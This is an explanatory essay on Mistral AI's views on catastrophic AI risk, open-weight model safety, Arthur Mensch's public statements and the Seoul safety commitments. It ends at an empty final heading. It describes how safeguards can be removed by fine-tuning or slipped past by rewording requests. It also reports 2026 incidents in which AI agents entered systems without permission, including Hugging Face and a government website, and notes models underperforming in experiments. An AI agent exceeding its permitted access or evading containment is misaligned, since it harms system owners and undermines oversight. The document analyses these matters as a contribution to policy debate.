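# Mistral AI's stance on catastrophic AI risk and its safety practices

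## Background: Mistral, catastrophic AI risk and how safety can be judged from outside

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google DeepMind; Lample, the chief science officer, and Lacroix, the chief technology officer, came from Meta. Mistral sells models, developer tools, applications and computing capacity to companies and governments, and says its fields include defence, energy and finance. It also runs a chatbot, Vibe, which was called Le Chat until May 2026.

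Mistral made its name by giving models away, and it is still best known for open-weight models, as Staley wrote in *What is Mistral AI?* (2026). It released its first, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 as a download that anyone could run, alter and build products on. Many others followed, up to Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. But Mistral has kept the weights of some models private and released others under licences that restrict commercial use.

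### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example through biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. A model that guided an amateur through growing a dangerous virus would pose such a risk. California defined the term in a law of September 2025, which the AI policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires that the harm come from a single incident and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The law excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

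Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a drastic, permanent loss of what intelligent life from Earth could become. This definition, the usual one, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*. An engineered plague would be a catastrophe if it killed a million people and an existential one if it killed everyone. A leader who scorns talk of extinction may still take the threat of bioweapons seriously.

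Arguments about existential risk are often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A single system that could do the work of a tax lawyer, a programmer and a chemist would qualify. Nearer-term worries are more often about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the knowledge needed to make them, such as a production method for nerve gas.

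Developers have two common ways to stop a model from handing out such knowledge. One is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for the nerve gas recipe. The other is to add a moderation layer, a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. Mistral makes such filters. In March 2026 it released Moderation 2, which also looks for attempts to trick a model out of its refusals (Mistral, 2026). Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a second filter, a small open-weight model that takes a rule phrased as a plain-language question, such as "Does this content promote violence against a protected group?", and returns a score. Mistral does not host Shieldstral, so users have to install and run it themselves, according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*.

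Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful output. If the model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous substance, for example, a tester might ask how people made it in the past. This rewording has worked on real models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

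A safety framework is a company document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it does if a model comes near that level. A risk threshold is the level at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has three thresholds. Meta may release a moderate-risk model with suitable protections, does not release a high-risk model, and stops developing a critical-risk model.

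### What changes when the weights are open

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Open weights are weights published for download, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. People often call such models open source, but most developers keep back the training data and code, which a fully open release would include.

Every request to a closed model goes to the developer's servers, where filters can screen both the request and the answer. The model can also refuse, and the developer can keep records and close the account of someone who repeatedly asks about nerve gas. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that users can bypass these safeguards once the weights are published.

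The filter is the first safeguard to be lost, because it is a separate program that someone running the weights on their own machine can leave out. A developer can publish an excellent filter alongside the model but cannot make anyone use it.

A model's refusals are stored in its weights, so they remain when someone downloads it, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which here means training the model a little further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Researchers have tried to build models that withstand this, so far without much success. In studies collected in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo such defences. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and once someone shares an altered copy, others need only download it. Safeguards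 can also be weakened by accident. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data had this effect. They also see less reason for alarm about the largest models, because running and retraining them takes so much computing power and expertise that mostly well-resourced groups could misuse them this way.

The developer does not know who is running the model or for what, cannot spot a pattern of abuse, and usually cannot trace a harmful use back to a person.

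A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but copies remain on other sites and private machines. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

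The remaining safeguards are those the developer applies before uploading the model. The most promising is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to bring out. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added after training. Results vary, though. Casper and colleagues describe one case where filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological threats and another, on gpt-oss, where it did not work. A developer can also attack its own model before release. OpenAI did this by fine-tuning gpt-oss for harmful purposes, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high risk. A company like Mistral has to rely mostly on this kind of work before release to make its models safe.

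The risk of releasing a model openly depends on what the model can do and what people can already get elsewhere. Defenders of open release often appeal to marginal risk, the harm a new model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If a comparable model is already on the internet, one more may change little. This argument is reasonable, but Bengio and colleagues point out that each release can add little risk compared with the one before while the total risk still grows substantially. The argument also doesn't justify releasing a model that is more capable than any open model already available.

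The case against open weights is mainly about misuse. Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases it. They wrote their framework at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, with staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Z.AI releases open weights itself, so their judgement is not disinterested. Even so, they conclude that open-weight developers should set more cautious thresholds than closed ones, because no later safeguard will catch what the first test misses.

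### What open weights are supposed to give in return

One claimed benefit of releasing a model's weights is outside scrutiny. Some safety research, including much of the work on how models function internally, requires the weights, and researchers who have them can test a developer's claims without permission. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers study a system close to the best of its day. Red teams can also attack an open model with the same tools a real attacker would use. But the weights alone don't allow a full check, because outsiders can't repeat the training or see what went into it without the training data and code.

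Open models also give users control. A hospital or a ministry can run one on its own machines, keep its records there, and work without an internet connection. It can also adapt the model to a language with few speakers or to a specialised task. Security teams can use an open model to look for flaws in their own systems without depending on a foreign supplier.

Another concern is the concentration of power. If capable models run only on the servers of a few firms, those firms decide who may use them and on what terms. École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026) covers a talk in which Mensch made a version of this argument to students. He warned that if two companies controlled everyone's access to information, democracy could not survive their power over thought. The argument also suits Mistral's business, though that doesn't make it wrong.

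Bengio and colleagues judge that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement but omit the condition. Most of the dispute is about whether a model meets that condition. Few people object to publishing a weak model, and only testing can settle whether a strong one is dangerous.

### What an outsider has to go on

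Developers know what data went into a model, what went wrong during its development and how the model performed on internal tests, but most of this never becomes public. People outside a company have to judge its safety from its leaders' statements, its promises, publications and releases, experts' grades, tests of its models and its dealings with regulators.

Leaders' statements show which dangers they take seriously, or want to appear to take seriously, but a chief executive can dismiss AGI while the company's engineers test carefully for bioweapons knowledge, and the reverse also happens. A pledge is more useful because it gives outsiders something specific to check, though it does not show that the company kept it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary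 commitments unevenly.

Published documents show what a company is willing to state publicly. The main ones are the safety framework and the model card, which describes a new model and often includes test results. Readers cannot tell from either what the company left out, and as of early 2026 no standard external audits checked whether developers follow their frameworks. Expert grades let people compare companies without reading every framework. But graders must rely largely on public information, so a bad grade may reflect bad practice or just sparse documentation.

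Tests of the models are the most direct evidence, and anyone can repeat them when the weights are open. But a model's response to particular requests under particular conditions is a poor guide to what it will do in the world. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores barely changed. Models have also performed below their real ability in experiments. A result for downloaded weights does not carry over to the same company's chatbot, or vice versa, because weights run without a filter may comply with a request that the chatbot would block.

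A release decision shows what a company did when money and reputation were at stake, but not what it knew at the time. If no disaster follows, the company may have judged well or been lucky. Its dealings with regulators show which rules it will accept and which it fights. Its reasons are harder to infer, because a firm may oppose a law for its cost while fully agreeing about the danger. Mistral has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out, among other things, how developers of the most advanced models should manage severe risks.

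A lack of public evidence does not prove that a company has no safety practices. Companies withhold test results to protect trade secrets or because the details would help an attacker, and a small firm may not have time to write up the work it does. Some evidence goes to governments instead. The Californian law requires the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models, and exempts those summaries from public records requests. Companies that sign the EU code also commit to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

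A company with reassuring safety results has good reason to publish them, so the longer it publishes none, the less likely it is that such results exist. This inference is weak for a company that never said it would publish anything, but much stronger for one that promised to.

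## What Mistral's leaders say about extreme AI risk, and how the arguments hold up

Arthur Mensch has made almost all of Mistral's public statements about extreme AI risk. His co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, seem to have said very little about it, so the company's known view is essentially his. Mensch has said a lot because reporters often ask him to respond when an American rival issues a warning, and he tends to answer bluntly.

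### The record from 2023 to 2026

Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, while Meta's Llama, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused. Mensch defended this on stage in October 2023, shortly after the model's release. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. He argued that whoever builds an application on a model should make it safe, and that the model's developer should give them the tools to do so. He thought the best method was to build a model that could answer anything and then tell it what to avoid.

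He also said, in a 2024 TIME profile of Mistral, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models."

His best-known remark dates from April of that year, when he told the New York Times that AGI rhetoric was "about creating God" and added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI." In *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, Hogg (2024) compared this with predictions by others in the industry. Elon Musk had said that week that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Mensch's former employer, Google DeepMind, thought AGI was only a few years off. Mensch still expected AI to change work quickly, and said workers had about two years to retrain.

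In June 2025 he told The Times that the main danger was deskilling, in which people let a machine think for them and lose the ability to do it themselves.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Mensch dismissed other AI executives' warnings about extreme risks. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, because "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, including its use to make biological weapons. When Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about these warnings on 20 February, he called them "mostly distraction tactics" and said that extreme risks "are still science fiction", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*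 (2026). He said the real danger in the near future was massive influence over how people think and vote, and that the people who talked about extreme risks were the ones who owned the tools for it. Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026) reports that he also warned against letting a few corporations control AI in his summit speech.

On 12 May 2026 Mensch testified under oath to a French National Assembly committee investigating France's digital dependence. Its chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked whether Anthropic's model Mythos was as powerful as people said. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mensch replied that one American competitor was very good at "marketing de la peur", the marketing of fear. He said AI models had been getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws for six months, but that the improvement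 was steady and predictable and was happening across every developer's models. He also said Mistral's own models could find all the flaws that people credited Mythos with finding.

Mensch used the phrase again a month later. On 5 June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide arrangement that would let AI companies agree to slow or suspend development without fearing that a rival would pull ahead, according to franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle, suggère à ses rivaux* (2026). On 10 June, Mensch argued that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

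By September the warnings had grown stronger. An Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that AI labs were "gambling with our lives". Amodei urged the labs to improve their models more slowly. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model did not meet its safety standards. The next day Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026) recounts these events in *A cover for the negligence* and adds that Mistral has no plans to slow down.

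Mensch was on France Inter again on 8 October, two days after Mistral launched Large 4. He said the company was only a few months from catching up with the American giants, and he played down apocalyptic risks, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Later that month he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on building the most advanced AI (Constantin, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, 2026).

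These remarks contain four separate arguments, and they are not equally good.

### "Creating God"

The argument about AGI has roughly three steps:

1. People who predict AGI are describing a godlike being.
2. There is no more reason to believe in that being than in God.
3. Nobody should plan for something they have no reason to believe in.

The first problem with Mensch's argument is that nothing about AGI in the ordinary sense is divine. A prediction of AGI is a claim about what software will be able to do, and people can check it by giving the software intellectual work. Some people in Silicon Valley do talk about AI in religious tones, and Mensch is entitled to find that silly. Their tone might explain why someone believes a prediction too easily, but it has no bearing on whether the prediction is true.

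Mensch also expects a great deal from the technology he declines to call AGI. He told the National Assembly that AI shifts intelligence from labour to capital and machines. He said Mistral's own use of AI already costs the equivalent of 10% of its payroll, and he expected all of Europe to reach that level within three or four years. He listed uses including mathematical research, running supply chains, and robots and drones. In October he said that Large 4 could work on a task for hours and that Mistral's models would become much better at mathematics within months. Even someone who doesn't believe in AGI could see from these expectations why people might want a plan.

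A better argument, close to his, is that AGI is a vague target and people have been bad at predicting when it will arrive. Musk's date passed without an AI that was smarter than any human in every area. If a government wrote rules to take effect "when AGI arrives", nobody could agree on whether they had taken effect. It makes more sense to watch for particular abilities, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent.

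Safety frameworks already set their thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks by what a model can do in that particular field. A model could cross one of these thresholds while performing poorly in an unrelated field such as tax law. So even if Mensch is entirely right about AGI, the case for preparing for catastrophic risk would hardly change.

His February remark goes further than the one about God, because the warnings put to him included biological weapons. He called them all extreme risks that are still science fiction. It's hard to know how much weight to put on "still". Taken literally, it allows that these risks could become real, which raises the question of how anyone would notice. A company that thought AI was ten years away from helping people make bioweapons could reasonably be sceptical if it said which test result would change its mind and ran that test on each new model.

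Experts disagree about the more speculative part of extreme risk. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Its 2025 edition recorded expert opinions on loss of control that ranged from implausible to likely, and some experts thought it fairly unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. Mensch's doubts are within that range, but his phrase "science fiction" wrongly suggests that the question is settled.

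### Mensch's own list of dangers

Mensch does think AI is dangerous. He has called deskilling the biggest danger on one occasion and AI's influence on how people think and vote the biggest on another. He also worries that a few companies will control AI, which he brings up in nearly everything he says. He told the National Assembly that he and his co-founders started Mistral to counter an oligopoly they saw forming.

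Mensch has described assistants such as ChatGPT and Musk's Grok as potential instruments of thought control. People increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and a handful of companies own the popular ones. Whoever trains a model affects its politics, and a small bias repeated across hundreds of millions of conversations could affect an election. This would not require a technical breakthrough, because people already use these assistants.

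Mensch is more specific about deskilling, and more willing to discuss his own products. He told the committee that people are a little lazy, and that the more a machine does for them, the less they think. Mistral has about ten designers working on human-machine interaction, and part of their job is to give users enough information and stimulation to stay involved in important decisions. That goal is in tension with Mistral's business, which is largely helping companies delegate tasks to AI. Mensch deserves some credit for describing a problem that his own products can cause.

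The dangers he lists are real, but that does not make talk of extreme risk a diversion. It would be a diversion only if it took away attention that the other dangers need, and he gives no reason to think it does. A government can protect elections and also require tests for bioweapons knowledge.

A risk can also be serious without being near. Suppose a disaster that would kill ten million people has a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given year. That averages 10,000 deaths a year, which would be worth a good deal of effort to prevent even though the disaster probably wouldn't happen in any particular decade. Mensch could fairly reply that someone made up the one in a thousand, and that with made-up numbers and large enough stakes one can justify anything. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, including an estimate of zero.

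The lists of concerns also overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said his two main concerns were that bad actors will misuse AI and that superintelligent systems might act outside human control, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Using a chatbot to steer an election would be a misuse of AI. And if a few people could control what everyone else thinks, as Mensch fears, that would be a catastrophe, possibly a permanent one.

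His list suits Mistral well. He told the committee that influence over culture and opinion doesn't directly concern the company, because its consumer business is not significant. Open weights and a European supplier are the natural answer to concentrated control. The dangers he dismisses include the misuse of AI for weapons, which open weights make harder to prevent. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, describes the same pattern in a business setting. In July, Mensch warned companies that closed AI providers keep their customers' data and compete with them, and the pitch ended "at Mistral's door".

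Open weights only partly address the problem of influence. They stop one company from deciding what every model tells people, but they also let propagandists run a model without a filter. Testing is needed to show how Mistral's own models handle propaganda.

Mensch leaves military use off the list and instead presents it as something Europe needs. In late May Pope Leo XIV called for international regulation of AI and criticised its use in war, RTÉ reported. "We're all for peace," Mensch replied, but he said Europe needed its own capabilities because it had threatening adversaries who used AI. Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope’s Comments Are a Big Problem* (2026) gives his answer more fully. Mensch had already told the National Assembly that France could not do without AI in autonomous systems, because Russia uses it heavily in drones and a country with nothing to counter them cannot deter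 an attack.

Mistral doesn't claim a say in how the French armed forces use its products. Mensch argues that elected governments have a legitimacy to make such decisions that companies lack. This is a serious argument, and people who dislike the power of AI companies should take it seriously. But it limits Mistral's role to explaining how reliable its tools are, and it leaves the company with no answer of its own to the worry that every country will reason the same way about its rivals and arm faster than anyone can make the systems safe.

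### Who gains from the warnings

Mensch's most frequent complaint is that American companies' warnings about AI risk serve their own interests. He says the companies frighten people, governments respond with rules, and the rules hurt smaller competitors more than the companies that asked for them.

Much of this is true. Firms of every size have to spend money to comply with rules, and that burden is heaviest for small ones. Mensch told the National Assembly that regulation in technology favours big firms, and that American firms have far more lobbyists in Brussels to shape how the rules apply. But Mistral had about 1,000 staff and a compliance team of five, which he called manageable for a company of its size, if tiresome. He worried more about founders just starting out. This suggests the rules were no great threat to Mistral itself, though it has lobbied hard over the EU's AI Act.

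Some people who do not compete with OpenAI share his suspicion. Pajot (2026), in *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, a briefing from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, examines the strategies behind the industry's sudden agreement on safety and warns of regulatory capture, where companies bend rules to their own advantage. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, note the irony that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from selling tools to defend against the cyberattacks that AI makes easier.

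Mensch has powerful allies in Washington. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned of a coordinated campaign of fearmongering. Donald Trump called people in the industry who raise the alarm "negative forces" and opposed any slowdown, according to RTL's *Nous devançons la Chine* (2026). They agree with Mensch that the labs should not slow down, but on little else. Trump wants to stay ahead of China, while Mensch wants Europe to depend less on the United States.

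Sacks is right that hardly any company's motives are purely altruistic, but his point is narrower than people take it to be. A selfish motive doesn't make a statement false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from warning people about house fires, which are a real danger.

Motive does matter when the speaker's word is the only evidence, but it matters much less when outsiders can check the claim. If Anthropic said that Mythos was dangerous without offering evidence, it would be sensible to discount the claim, since a frightening model is also an impressive one. Some behaviour is also hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI gave up a product launch when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the researcher who left Anthropic gave up a job.

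Mensch's answer about Mythos shows that the complaint settles little. He objected that other American and Chinese models, and Mistral's, could do the same hacking, not that Mythos's skills were fake. If so, Anthropic was wrong to present Mythos as special, and the danger is more widespread than Anthropic suggested. The danger would be greater still if models with these skills were available as open weights. His claim about Mistral's models also calls for caution, because finding a flaw that somebody has already announced is much easier than finding it first.

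If the leading American labs slowed down and Mistral did not, Mistral would catch up sooner, so a lab that slows down alone is hardly protecting a monopoly. But an agreement that bound every lab might freeze the current ranking, with Mistral well behind. Anthropic proposed this second kind of coordination in June, so Mensch had real grounds for suspicion, though a fair agreement could in principle let followers catch up to an agreed level before they stopped.

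The biggest gap in Mensch's argument is that many of the people who warn about extreme risks do not sell AI. Bengio and Hinton are academics. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks and grades AI companies on safety. In March 2023 it published an open letter, signed by Bengio, asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Mistral did not exist yet, so the letter can hardly have been meant to hold it back. Musk also signed and launched his own AI company the same year, which is the kind of behaviour Mensch complains about, but many other signatories had nothing to sell.

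Mensch knows this side of the debate. Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks* announced a public conversation between him and Hinton, scheduled for 8 June 2026, two days before franceinfo published his complaint about competitors who market fear. He might say that the academics are sincere but mistaken, and that companies make use of them. That could be right, but to show it he would have to explain where the academics go wrong, not just point to the companies' motives.

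Besides, the test of commercial interest applies to everyone. Hinton has compared technology companies that resist AI regulation to oil companies that oppose environmental rules. Hogg made a similar point about Mensch in 2024, suggesting that his wish for light regulation might partly explain why he dismissed the more worrying predictions. Mistral has also benefited from its rivals' troubles. When Brian Hall joined as marketing chief in June 2026, he thanked Anthropic and the US government for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position, The Next Web reported. If commercial interest were enough to discredit a view, it would discredit Mensch's as well as Altman's and Amodei's, leaving only the views of people without a product, many of whom are worried.

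### Careless engineering or a control problem

Mensch makes his most practical argument in the CNBC interview. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser, sometimes do harm, and he attributes this to developers' negligence in failing to contain and monitor them. He argues that better engineering fixes this, so there is no need to slow down.

Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) quotes him at greater length on the remedy: "You need to have the right monitoring in place." He added that Mistral gives the businesses it works with systems for this. International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises his point as a call for systems that can contain and monitor increasingly autonomous agents. Few safety researchers would object to this. Containment and monitoring are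 among the main things they work on, partly because they don't trust training alone to make a model behave.

His account can be checked against the incidents of 2026. In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open-weight models. That month, as Constantin notes, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet three times during testing and had each time entered an organisation's real systems. In September an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission.

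Mensch has independent support on the first of these. Pajot attributes the Hugging Face incident mainly to gaps in OpenAI's security settings and accuses the company of shifting its responsibility onto the technology. The accusation is fair for any company that describes its own accident as a warning about AI in general. Such a company should tell the public about its security failure before it discusses the dangers of the technology.

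Still, an agent needs containment because of what it might do without it. Other people read these events as signs of a control problem, the difficulty of keeping a capable system within the limits its developer intended when nobody has told it to cross them. The two readings are compatible, since a bad setting can explain how an agent was able to get out without explaining why it did.

How well Mensch's argument holds up depends on what the agents were told to do. It works well if testers told an agent to break into a practice target and it broke into a real one because someone had left a connection open. Carelessness would explain most of that incident. The argument works poorly if an agent with an ordinary task got around a restriction because that was the quickest way to finish. Fixing the setting that let it through would block that route, but the agent would still tend to get around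 restrictions, and a more capable agent would be better at finding other routes.

The pattern counts somewhat against Mensch. Two of the best-funded AI companies in the world had agents enter systems they should not have entered, and at Anthropic it happened three times, during tests, when one would expect people to be watching. Perhaps both companies were sloppy, or perhaps containment is hard. If it is hard, "negligence" is a less useful word, and Mensch himself gave a reason to think it is hard when he told CNBC that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". Engineers can guard against the unexpected to some extent by limiting what an agent can reach, but agents are useful because they can reach things such as files, email and payments, so every limit makes them less useful.

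His remedy also suits Mistral's business customers better than its other users. Mistral can give a bank a monitoring system along with its agents, but someone who downloads a Mistral model and connects it to tools at home can leave the monitor out, just as they can leave out a filter. That matters more with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent can take harmful actions rather than only give bad advice.

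Slowing down is compatible with better engineering, though Mensch treats them as alternatives. If agents become more capable faster than anyone learns to contain them, a slower pace gives engineers more time. OpenAI slowed down in a small way when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, holding back one model without stopping its research.

Defenders of Mensch might point to aviation, which became safe largely because people investigated crashes and fixed their causes while planes kept flying. The comparison is reasonable, since most accidents with agents so far have been small enough to learn from in this way. But regulators do ground a type of aircraft when it crashes and nobody knows why, and the comparison assumes that the first AI accidents will be survivable. Loupia (2026), in *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, reported in November that Hinton expects an AI "Chernobyl" this year or next,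 such as a huge failure of electricity or banking. He wants models checked before companies release them, a much less drastic measure than a general halt. In September an Anthropic engineer went further, putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next few years above 10% and calling for a slowdown, according to Saillofest (2026), in *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA*. Nobody can verify that estimate, but even someone who thinks it far too high could want developers to find out why an agent entered a government website before they build a stronger one.

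Mensch's best reason for not slowing down is probably that Mistral is behind the leading companies. "Today, we do not yet own the best language models," he wrote in June. If Mistral paused while the leaders carried on, the most dangerous models would arrive at much the same time, and Europe would depend on somebody else's models. That is a decent argument, at least while Mistral's models can do only what other available models can. It gets weaker as the company catches up, and Mensch told CNBC that Mistral's next generation would close the gap "very significantly".

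### Whether his view has moved

Mensch's position has changed on one subject, accidents. In 2023 he treated a model as a neutral tool, comparing it to a programming language, which does nothing until somebody writes a program in it. In 2026 he described dynamic systems that act in ways their owners don't expect. He now also worries about accidents in which the technology itself does something nobody asked for.

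His view of who is responsible for safety hasn't changed. In 2023 he assigned it to the makers of applications, with Mistral supplying the tools, and in 2026 he assigned it to the businesses that run agents, with Mistral supplying the monitoring. The charge of negligence is consistent with this view, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves when things went wrong and so were responsible by his own rule.

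Critics like Bengio and Hinton see an agent that strays into the wrong computer system and an AI that escapes human control as the same kind of failure at different levels of ability, which would make the small incidents early evidence about the large ones. Mensch has not drawn that conclusion either, and treats the small incidents as bugs. Nine days after telling CNBC that agents do unexpected things, he played down the apocalypse on the radio and promised to catch up with the Americans within months.

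Which of them is right depends largely on what happens as agents improve. Mensch's account will look good if developers learn from each accident and agents go astray less often even as they become more capable, but not if accidents become more serious at companies that are trying hard to prevent them. Mistral expects to reach the front of the field in a few months, so it will soon collect some of that evidence from its own models.

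## The Seoul safety pledge and what Mistral did about it

In October 2023, Mensch said that whoever builds an application should make it safe. Within seven months, Mistral had joined two international statements that give model developers much of that responsibility. In the second, signed in Seoul, it promised to publish a specific document by a set date, which makes this promise easier for outsiders to check than most.

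### The Bletchley talks on testing

At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, leaders of several governments, including France's, met executives from Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to discuss safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the session, they agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, including for harmful capabilities. Developers were responsible for running safety tests and fixing any problems they found. Companies that deploy models and the people who use them also had responsibilities, so Mensch could have agreed to this without giving up his view.

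It is unclear how much the companies promised. In the chair's statement, they only recognise the importance of working with governments on testing. But according to a British minister's account published by the UK Parliament, companies had committed to work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute so that it could test their most advanced models before release.

Mistral does not seem to have announced a testing agreement with any government institute. The closest it came was in October 2026, when it said it was red teaming Large 4 with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and "state authorities" before releasing the weights. These testers got a version with less moderation and stronger cyber capabilities, which is useful for finding dangers. But Mistral did not name the authorities, so outsiders cannot ask them what they tested or found.

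### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a follow-up summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Mistral, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. About a month earlier, Mensch had told the New York Times that he didn't believe in AGI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025.

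The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published its first one that September.

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, beginning with risk assessment. Companies have to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards would work against it. This is demanding for an open-weight developer, because it is foreseeable that somebody will run the model without the filter and train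 it to stop refusing requests.

Each company also has to set risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It can define them by what a model can do, an estimate of the risk, the model's safeguards, or the setting in which people will use it. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company has to monitor how close its models are. It must take advice on the thresholds from trusted parties such as its home government, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable.

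This leaves companies a lot of room to decide what counts as severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Elon Musk's xAI sets a much lower threshold, a non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Both definitions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

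Even Mensch, who calls extreme risks science fiction, could set a threshold in good conscience, because he can define what would count as dangerous without predicting that any model will reach that level.

Companies must then say how they will keep risks below their thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting unreleased weights from theft, and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They may go on developing or releasing that model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", with no exception for a company whose competitors carry on.

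In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving their methods, to assign staff and enough resources, and to report publicly on how they are carrying out the pledge. They must explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in assessing their models and checking that they follow their own framework. They may withhold details that would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share them with trusted parties such as their home government.

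The companies also endorsed existing good practices, including internal and external red teaming for severe threats, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and publishing what a model can and cannot do.

These commitments are all voluntary, and the text specifies no enforcer or penalty. The companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly announce the changes and explain why.

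### What Mistral has published

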